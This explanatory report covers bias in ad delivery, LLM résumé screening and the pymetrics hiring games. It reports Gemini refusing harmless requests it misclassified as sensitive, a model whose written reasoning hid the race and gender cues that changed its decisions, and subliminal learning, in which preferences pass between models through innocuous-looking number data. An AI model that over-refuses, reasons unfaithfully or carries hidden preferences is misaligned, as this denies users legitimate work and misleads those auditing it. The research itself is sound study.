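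While an ad is running, the system repeatedly measures the variance and multiplies the advertiser's bids up or down to shift the audience. The model that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* observes that if the system works, the effect is the same as using those characteristics directly. That is true of the group totals, but the effect on individuals may differ, as it did in Lipton and colleagues' hiring simulation, where women with short hair lost places to men with long hair. A woman whose online behaviour resembles a typical man's might gain nothing from a system meant to reach more women.

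In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues criticise what the settlement measures. Suppose men see a job ad 600 times and women 400 times, when each group should account for half. Meta could eliminate the variance by cutting men's views to 400, which would not help any women, or by showing the ad another 200 times to women who had already seen it. Because every ad counts equally towards the target, Meta could also concentrate on small advertisers and leave the ads with the largest audiences unchanged.

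The terms allow these things, but that does not prove that Meta did any of them. To test the system in practice, the researchers ran the same real ads with and without it. With the system, the variance fell, but each ad reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. Advertisers therefore paid for the correction, and users as a whole saw fewer opportunities for the same budget. An alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so fairness did not require this loss.

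The outside reviewer that Meta pays to check its compliance would not have found this, because the reviewer works from summary figures that Meta supplies, and these do not include costs.

### European rulings on job ads

The campaign group Global Witness tested this by advertising real vacancies on Facebook, with neutral wording and images, in six countries, including the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom. It told British regulators that men made up 96 per cent of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75 per cent for pilots, while women made up 95 per cent for nursery nurses and 77 per cent for psychologists.

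These tests led to complaints in the Netherlands and France. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's delivery of job ads was prohibited indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral practice that puts one sex at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute held that the tests created a presumption of discrimination and that Meta had failed to refute it. It also held that Meta, which has the data, must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

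The ruling is not legally binding, but a court would have to consider it, according to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, CNN). Meta had already stopped employers from targeting ads by gender in the Netherlands and more than 40 other European countries and territories. That restriction limits advertisers' choices but leaves Facebook's own predictions in place.

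France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, added details from Berty Bannor, a lawyer at one of the Dutch complainants. Bannor said that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used age, gender, interests and location. The complainants had also found differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. The interview contains no new measurements, and the tests behind the complaints date from 2023 or earlier. Those tests are therefore weak evidence of how Meta delivers job ads in late 2026, particularly if it has changed its system in response to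 the French watchdog, which gave it three months to act.

### Whether delivery reflects users' interests

Platforms defend skewed delivery by arguing that advertisers want to reach people who are likely to click, and that users would rather see ads that interest them. This defence is reasonable for many products. Ali and colleagues found that an ad for country music albums reached a mostly white audience and an ad for hip-hop albums reached a mostly Black audience, and they accept that the system could be working as intended.

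But it cannot explain Lambrecht and Tucker's result on Facebook, where women were more interested in the careers ad than men but saw it less often. When price causes the skew, who sees an ad depends partly on what other companies will pay to reach the same people.

Even where interests do differ, a system that maximises clicks can greatly exaggerate the difference. Suppose 300 of every 10,000 men and 100 of every 10,000 women would click on an ad for mechanics, and the employer can afford 10,000 views. If the system can distinguish users only by sex, showing the ad only to men will get 300 clicks, while an even split will get 200. The system will therefore show the ad to no women, although they make up a quarter of the interested people. Better data on individuals would strengthen the platforms' defence, because a system that could recognise the 100 interested women would get more clicks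 by including them.

Those women can also do little to correct the mistake. A Facebook user cannot look up the job ads that the system has withheld, whereas anyone can buy a magazine aimed at the other sex and see its ads. Users can delete some of the interests that Facebook has inferred about them, but Ali and colleagues note that they cannot control inferences about what does not interest them. A click is also only a proxy for what matters to a job seeker. Someone may ignore an ad for an unfamiliar career several times before considering it, but a system that predicts clicks will stop showing the ad to similar people.

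A platform could test the defence by showing some job ads to a random sample of the target audience, one of the remedies Ali and colleagues suggest. The click rates would show how much men's and women's interests differ when both have the same chance to see the ad. If the difference were small, it would be hard to attribute a 96 per cent male audience to users' preferences.

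## Language models given open-ended instructions

An employer who pastes job applications into a chatbot and asks it to "rank the best candidates" has not chosen a quantity for it to pursue, as someone does for an advertising system by choosing, for example, clicks per dollar. The chatbot will still return a ranking, based on some standard of "best" that neither the employer nor the developer wrote down. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a vast collection of text.

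Learned patterns and unclear objectives can both contribute to disparities in the same answer. An application contains many cues about its writer, such as a name, a college or a turn of phrase, and training may have linked these cues to ability or character. A vague instruction to pick the "best candidate" doesn't tell the model to ignore them. A hospital that doubts the construct validity of its label can inspect the label's recorded values, but a general-purpose model has no recorded values for "best candidate" to inspect.

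### Where the missing criterion comes from

Part of the standard comes from the training text. A language model is trained to give a high probability to the word that comes next. If people on the internet often mock a way of speaking as ignorant, a model will predict that text better by raising the probability of "ignorant" after such speech, so it can learn the association without any developer intending it.

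Developers also decide which text to train on. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, summarise research finding that automatic filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately remove African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. It makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets.

Developers also commonly use human ratings to adjust a language model after its initial training. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. But raters have different standards. Suppose 60 of 100 raters like confident cover letters and 40 like modest ones. A reward model that gives each letter a single score will score the confident ones higher, so the language model learns to write what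 the majority likes, although nobody asked the raters what makes a good employee. In research that Haq and Saldías cite, reward models were also 4 per cent less accurate on average with African American English, and often scored it lower than standard English.

Models fill in what open-ended instructions leave unspecified from the wording of the prompt, sometimes from words that seem to have little to do with the decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements contained coded exclusionary language, the models gave their lowest ratings when playing Black job seekers, about 6.8 for both men and women. Within any racial group, gender changed the ratings by at most 0.16 points.

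### A diversity goal applied where it was not meant

Developers can also supply a criterion themselves without saying where it applies. In February 2024, Google added a feature for creating images of people to its Gemini chatbot. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were soon sharing images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch.

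Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. A request for a picture of football players doesn't specify their ethnicity, and users around the world may not want to see players of only one, so Google tuned the feature to show a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a request for a white veterinarian or for people in a particular historical setting. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it misclassified them as sensitive.

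A human illustrator told to "show a range of people" would probably understand that the instruction does not apply to German soldiers of the 1940s. Google could have told the system to vary only what the request leaves open, but the system would still have to determine what a historical setting leaves open. Google tried to correct one disparity and produced a different one because it did not state the goal's limits.

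Raghavan's account is short and comes from the company responsible. It doesn't describe the tuning data or estimate how many requests went wrong. Still, the two causes it gives fit the two kinds of complaint, and Google had little to gain from producing such pictures on purpose.

### Dialect as a cue

Associations with dialect are harder to notice than the Gemini errors because they can affect a decision without anyone mentioning race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American English version with the same meaning. For example, one tweet began "I be so happy" and its pair began "I am so happy".

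The researchers placed each tweet in a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that a model gave to possible next words. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.3 per cent after the dialect version of a tweet and 0.2 per cent after the standard version, the model would associate the word 1.5 times as strongly with the dialect. They averaged these comparisons over many tweets and several wordings of the sentence. They also tested unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

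The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The words that GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers explicitly mentioned African Americans, its top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose to convict in 68.7 per cent of cases when the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For murderers, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases for the dialect and 22.8 per cent for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the association than of the harm it would cause.

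Human ratings had changed only the open stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which developers had trained further with human feedback, and measured how favourable each model's top words were on a scale from −2 to 2. For openly named African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers' explanation is that developers filter out open racism and train against it because people recognise it, but had no comparable safeguard against prejudice about dialect. A test that names racial groups could therefore give a misleadingly good result. (The comparison covers one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.)

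Those models are now old, but later studies found similar associations in newer ones. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on 350 encyclopedia passages in seven German dialects, each paired with a standard German version. The models had to decide, for example, which of two writers to send to a careers stall for psychiatrists and which to send to one for farmworkers. Every model showed bias against dialect writers. The models had not simply copied the human stereotype, because Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, while the models linked them with unfriendliness in a separate word-association test.

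How an employer sets up a comparison also matters. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets and had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave the standard versions better ratings on almost every trait. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations for articulateness and close to zero for determination. When the models saw both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Employers who ask a model for a ranking are also having it compare candidates side by side.

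In both studies, naming the dialect often made the bias worse, whereas naming African Americans in the earlier experiment had produced flattering words. Training that discourages negative statements about racial groups may therefore not extend to dialects.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the rating gaps by training Llama-3.1-8B to give each dialect tweet the rating it had given the standard version. The gaps shrank for about half of the traits but widened for others, including intelligence. The results were less consistent when the model compared tweets side by side.

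A smaller test, with only 15 pairs of sentences, suggests that the association can affect job recommendations in another commercial model. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku matched writers of African American English to the job of janitor 14 times and software engineer once. For the same content in standard English, it chose janitor 8 times and software engineer 7 times.

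### Résumé audits that point in different directions

Almost all résumés include a name, though few are written in dialect. Labour economists have long tested employers by sending them matching applications under names associated with different groups, and researchers now do the same with language models. Their results with models differ even on which group the models favour.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. They added names to 554 real résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10 per cent closest to each description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9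 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 tests that compared them.

This result depended on how common the names were. The researchers had chosen white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black men's names, roughly matching the ratio of the two groups in the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9 per cent of tests and white names in 22.2 per cent. Using equally common names better separates race from the familiarity of a name, but the original comparison better represents what applicants would face, since Black applicants can't choose how often their names appear in the training text.

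Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave chat models a yes-or-no question about whether to interview a candidate. With simple prompts like those used in earlier audits, plus an instruction not to discriminate, gaps in interview rates almost vanished. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text about Meta, the racial gap rose to between 6 and 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and women over men.

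It is not clear why the context had this effect. Phrases praising diversity in Meta's description could have explained the direction of the gap, but the gap remained about as large when the researchers deleted them. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Each change of wording may move the model's cutoff. A slight preference can decide the result for candidates close to the cutoff, but not for those far above or below it.

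An employer would not have noticed the bias by reading the models' reasoning. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal numbers. They measured the average difference in these numbers between inputs about Black and white people, and between inputs about men and women, then shifted the numbers to the midpoint as the model ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all the open models they tested, and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also worked when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network. But the method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which employers who rent a commercial chatbot do not have.

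### Audits from 2026

The largest recent audit found that the direction of the gap differs between an older model and newer ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of Black Americans on one and white Americans on the other. The study used a similar method to test 13 of the models for gender bias.

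| Model | Racial gap in callbacks (percentage points) | Gender gap in callbacks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
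| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that economists had found among large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and the largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the pattern in the original text and then, in some models, removed it. This is plausible, but the study included only one model from 2023, and the researchers did not examine how any company trained its models. They also used a single short prompt and switched off reasoning in models that had it, so GPT-5.4-mini, which showed no gap, might show one if given realistic detail like that added by Karvonen and Marks.

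A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applications different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent of the total. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average, because some favoured the Black name and others the white one. These applicants were still accepted or rejected because of a name, which resembles the arbitrariness that Cooper and colleagues found in models that predict reoffending.

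*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. Some models scored the named versions lower, regardless of the race or gender the name suggested, and others scored them higher.

Deleting names would not remove the other cues to a candidate's background. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 nameless résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. The versions differed only in a short section on community work, activities and interests, which pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine models identified the intended background 76 per cent of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their success rate ranged from 9 to 69 per cent.

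A model that can recognise a characteristic may not use it, as with race in X-rays. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the résumés for suitability, any difference common to the minority candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. But most models recommended everyone for the shortlist, so that part of the test could not reveal a disparity. The candidates were also well qualified by design.

### Forced choices and stable preferences

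Many audits make a model choose between two almost identical candidates, which may produce a preference the model would not otherwise show. Suppose a model's internal scores for two résumés are 80.01 and 80.00. The model will probably declare a tie if the prompt allows it, but if the prompt forbids ties, it may choose the higher-scoring résumé every time, and the audit will record selection rates of 100 and 0 per cent.

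Chen and Xiao found evidence of this problem. When they banned ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first, and a comparison with Anglo candidates gave an impact ratio of 0.39, far below the 0.8 warning level. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 per cent of comparisons, and the apparent disparity disappeared.

The objection is therefore serious for audits that force a choice, but it doesn't invalidate the other evidence. The 18-model audit in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) allowed ties and presented each pair in both orders, which stops a preference for the first position from favouring either group. Kondapally and colleagues let the models give both tweets the same rating, and still found gaps. Gao and colleagues, like Karvonen and Marks, had the models judge each candidate separately, so the answer could not depend on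 which of two résumés came first. A yes-or-no answer can still magnify a tiny difference near the cutoff.

When two equally good applicants compete for the last interview, employers often have to choose one, and a slight preference can decide which. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models did not reliably abstain when candidates were equally qualified. Many also failed to choose the better candidate consistently when there was one, which is a problem for every applicant, regardless of any gap between groups.

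In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, the bias ran in the same direction for every model and company that showed a gap, but its size varied from almost nothing to 15 points depending on the model, the context and the wording of the anti-bias instruction. Across different audits, even the direction changed. A finding of bias therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and set of applicants, so it is hard to say that a model favours one group in general. The bias can still do harm, because an employer who adds a paragraph about company culture could unintentionally change who gets interviews.

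### A preference for machine-written text

These audits usually cover race and gender, but a screening model can also treat applicants differently depending on how they produced their résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models consistently preferred résumés they had generated to equivalent ones written by people. The preference persisted after the researchers controlled for content quality. It was stronger in larger models, which may be more sensitive to stylistic features like their own.

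The disadvantaged applicants form an unusual algorithmic group that includes anyone who writes without a chatbot and may include people whose chatbot comes from a different company than the employer's. No protected characteristic defines this group, but it could overlap with a protected group if, for example, older applicants use chatbots less often.

Applicants can reduce this disadvantage by rewriting their résumés with the model the employer uses, but they first have to know which model that is. If all applicants did this, employers would be choosing among résumés that the model had made more alike.

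### Preferences that pass through meaningless data

Models can also acquire preferences from other models, through data in which people can see no preference at all. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the usual procedure:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
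2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before, although the word "cat" appears nowhere in its new training data. (A "preference" here is only a tendency to give certain answers.)

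This happens partly because the instruction changes how often the teacher produces each number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this in small versions of the Pythia model, using artificial sequences that imitated the frequencies of the teacher's numbers. These sequences passed on 40 to 92 per cent as much of the preference as the original ones did. No single number reveals the preference, just as no single weak signal revealed group membership in the lending example.

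The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The table gives the percentage of answers that named wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

| System prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
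|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen …" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT …" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The large effects appeared only when the named prompt was the same in training and testing. The researchers used LoRA, a training method that uses little compute because it leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak or absent when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole network. The researchers suggest that an add-on of the right size matches the teacher's numbers through a change that also happens to alter the favourite animal.

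The two models usually also need a common origin. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between the Qwen and OLMo families in either direction. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which preferences passed between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

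Developers often train models on text from other models, and these findings mean that they cannot rule out a preference about a social group by reading that text or deleting every mention of the group from it. But the animal experiments do not show that a hiring disparity would pass between models in the same way or be large enough to affect applicants. Researchers have begun to test demographic biases, as in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026). A direct test for hiring would train a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favours certain names, then run a résumé audit on the student under a different system prompt.

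## A hiring system built on computer games

An employer who asks a chatbot for the "best candidates" leaves the definition of "best" to the model. The hiring company pymetrics instead had employers define it by naming current employees who did a job well. It then trained a model to find applicants who played a set of computer games similarly to those employees. The model received no names, résumés or demographic details, but for some positions it still recommended Black and Asian applicants much less often than other applicants.

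Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this in the company's own records. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. They include recommendations about real people, many of whom applied to several employers, whereas most earlier studies of hiring had to use invented applicants or data from a single employer. The company supplied the records voluntarily and could not veto the results.

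### How "a good hire" became a pattern of play

1. The employer chooses at least 50 current employees in the role, and they play the games.
2. A model learns to tell these employees apart from random profiles in the pymetrics database.
3. Each applicant plays 12 or 16 games, which are meant to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. In one of them, players pop balloons.
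4. The model turns the applicant's play into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means "recommend", and a lower one means "do not recommend".
5. The employer decides whom to interview.

The models recommended 58.2 per cent of applicants for the average position. Each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. This assumption is plausible, but they did not have the employers' final decisions, and some employers received recommendations in three or five grades rather than two.

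The employer wants someone who will do the job well, but the label records only whether a profile belongs to one of the chosen employees or to a random player. A good hire is therefore defined as someone who plays like the current staff. The model is not trained to tell good employees from bad ones, and some of the random players might have been excellent at the job. It can give weight to anything that distinguishes the staff from the random players, including habits that have nothing to do with the work.

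Suppose 80 per cent of the chosen employees belong to group A, compared with half of the random players. A habit in the balloon game has no bearing on the job, but 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B have it. The habit will then appear in 56 per cent of the employees' profiles and 50 per cent of the random ones. The model will learn to favour it, and so to favour group A. One such habit makes little difference, but the models use dozens of features, and small effects like this one add up.

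Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suspects that something like this happened. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Bana guessed that behaviour in the games was a proxy for race, and that the workforces used for training probably weren't very diverse. Popping balloons is supposed to reveal attitudes to risk, for example, but caution may mean something different for a person close to the poverty line. Bana said the study has no causal evidence for this, and it had no data on the make-up of the employers' staff.

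### The checks before a model went live

The company had tried to prevent such disparities. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) promised to "proactively debias each of our algorithms" to meet US standards. Outside researchers audited the process in 2020, with funding from pymetrics. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports that the company tested each model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group. Every group's impact ratio had to be above 0.8. Data scientists tried different combinations of game features to find a model that met this condition and predicted well. If they found none, they did not release a model. The company was already doing the kind of deliberate search for a fairer model that legal scholars recommend.

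The auditors confirmed that the code did what pymetrics claimed. They fed it distorted data about employees and could not get a biased model past the test. The models used no demographic data and no obvious proxies such as postcodes. But the way people played differed by race. The auditors compared 64 game features between every pair of racial groups, and 112 or 214 of the 640 comparisons showed significant differences, depending on the statistical test.

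A model can pass this test and still produce a large disparity in use, because the people who apply for a particular job may not resemble the bias group. Suppose a model passes 41 per cent of Black players and 50 per cent of white players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.82. If the white applicants for a finance job play more like the bank's staff than white players in general do, their pass rate might be 55 per cent. With the same model and a Black pass rate still at 41 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.75. The selection procedure may make such failures more likely, because if more predictive models also tend to be more unequal, choosing the most predictive model with a ratio above 0.8 will often produce one only just above that threshold.

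Wilson and colleagues recognised that the bias group might be unrepresentative. They were partly reassured because the company said it rechecked models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but they did not audit that step. The company may have replaced some of the models that Bommasani and colleagues later flagged, though only after those models had screened people.

### Pooled rates and single positions

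Bommasani and colleagues count a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. They tested only positions with enough applicants who had stated their race.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
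|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

About a quarter of Black applicants' applications, 39,986 in total, went to positions where the model fell below the 0.8 standard, and 30.7 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. The pooled rates do not show this. For Black applicants the pooled ratio is 52.5 / 58.3, or about 0.90, which is above the standard, and the company's researchers had earlier published pooled results that also gave no sign of a problem.

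To explain how pooling hides these gaps, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
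| Warehouse | 65 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 1.18 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both | 105 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 0.91 |

The finance model fails the standard by a wide margin, but the pooled figure passes. A Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing from the warehouse model's higher rate. US guidance on discrimination also applies to each job separately, so the job is the right unit for judging an employer's decisions.

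The real gaps were concentrated in the same way. If the flagged models had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded. That would have raised the pooled Black rate from 52.5 to about 60 per cent, higher than the white rate. The flagged positions can therefore account for the whole pooled difference. In the remaining positions, Black applicants may have done about as well as white applicants, or they may have applied more often to positions that recommended most people. Only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so large reversals, like a warehouse model that heavily favoured Black applicants, must have been rare.

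Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance. The researchers corrected for this with a method that should limit false alarms to about 5 per cent of the flagged positions. Without the correction, they would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants instead of 82. Comparing each group with whichever group did best also makes chance gaps look larger. But Hispanic applicants were about as scarce in the data as Black applicants, and the same method flagged only six positions for them, so chance can't explain much of the result.

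After the correction, the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions but only 2 of 64 sales positions. Gaps between men and women were much rarer, with 17 positions flagged for adverse impact on women and one for adverse impact on men. When the researchers combined race and gender, 43.8 per cent of Black women's applications and 35.4 per cent of Black men's went to positions with an adverse impact on their group. Part of the increase from combining race and gender comes from the method, since the highest rate among many small groups tends to be higher than the highest among a few large ones.

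### Rejection from every position

Because all 156 employers used one vendor, researchers can also use the records to study algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms. Creel and Hellman had argued that exclusion by many employers at once is a serious harm. The pymetrics study, which Creel co-authored, measured how often the models rejected someone for every position that person had applied to.

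Some employers used the same model, so an applicant who failed at one was certain to fail at any other that used it. There were 42 such models, but very few people applied to two employers that shared one. More often, employers used different but related models. Twelve of the games were common to all positions, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. Someone who was tired or distracted when they played would take the same results into every application during that time.

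Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10 per cent from all four. Among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4 per cent from all ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the second figure represents about 20 people. Of all applicants, 84 per cent applied to just one position.

Some people would be rejected everywhere they applied even if the models' decisions were unrelated. If every position independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the overall average, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and about one in 6,000 people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and found more repeated rejection, for every number of applications, than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

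The researchers then applied the same test to an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of repeated rejection was almost exactly what would be expected if the companies' decisions were independent. They suggest that the excess of repeated rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it appears. The economists designed their applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about which ones to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and the records contain no independent measure of it, so they don't show whether employers agreed for good reason or made the same mistake. Real applicants also stop applying once they find a job, so those with ten applications probably include many who had already failed several times, whereas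 the invented applicants kept applying regardless of the results.

A simulation addresses the second of these problems. An algorithm produces the same output whenever it receives the same data, so pymetrics could run real applicants through models for jobs they had never applied for. It scored 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models, and each applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models, or about 11 per cent.

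At least one model recommended each applicant, but applicants can't apply everywhere. If the least successful person applied to ten positions with randomly chosen models, the chance that all ten would reject them is about one in three. With 25 applications, it is still about 6 per cent. For someone whom half of the models would recommend, the chance of ten rejections is about one in a thousand. An average rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk for the people whom the fewest models recommend.

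A more realistic version of the simulation limited each person to the models that had actually assessed them, plus any model that had assessed someone else who applied through one of those. This gave people an average of 145 models to choose from, compared with the 1.23 that had actually assessed them. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent. The simulation set the number of applications in advance, so the need for extra applications can't come from successful people dropping out, but it could still come from real differences in ability. A recommendation only gets an applicant to a human recruiter, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

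### Missing evidence about race and performance

Race is missing for about 60 per cent of applicants, since employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about it and applicants could decline to answer. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the problem, because they could not count affected people who did not state their race or test positions where too few applicants did. The number of people affected is almost certainly higher than they report, but the reported share of positions with an adverse impact could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

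The study applied a US standard to applicants from around the world. Only 16 per cent said they lived in the United States, over half gave no country, and the most common city was London. A flagged position could prompt an investigation under US rules, but a flag is not a finding that an employer broke the law.

Whether these disparities are bias depends on whether the scores predict how well people do the job. Neither the study nor the 2020 audit tested this, though the auditors saw a confidential presentation of the company's own validation results and urged the company to publish them. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the first stage, regardless of score, and see how they do. If the applicants the model would have rejected did just as well at work, the employer would have no reason to accept the disparity.

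The study also does not identify which patterns of play caused the gaps. A developer could look for them by removing game features one at a time, or by retraining a flagged model on a more diverse set of employees and measuring how much the gap shrinks. The researchers had no access to the development process and could not tell whether pymetrics could have found a fairer model at a similar cost.

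The data agreement allowed the company to start fixing any problems and have that work described in the paper, but the paper describes no such work. Harver, another hiring-software firm, announced in August 2022 that it had completed its purchase of pymetrics (Harver, 2022), so it owned the system for only the last few months of the period studied. Harver did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Harver may have changed the models since December 2022, and outsiders cannot check without new data from the company.

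## Testing for disparities no one predicted

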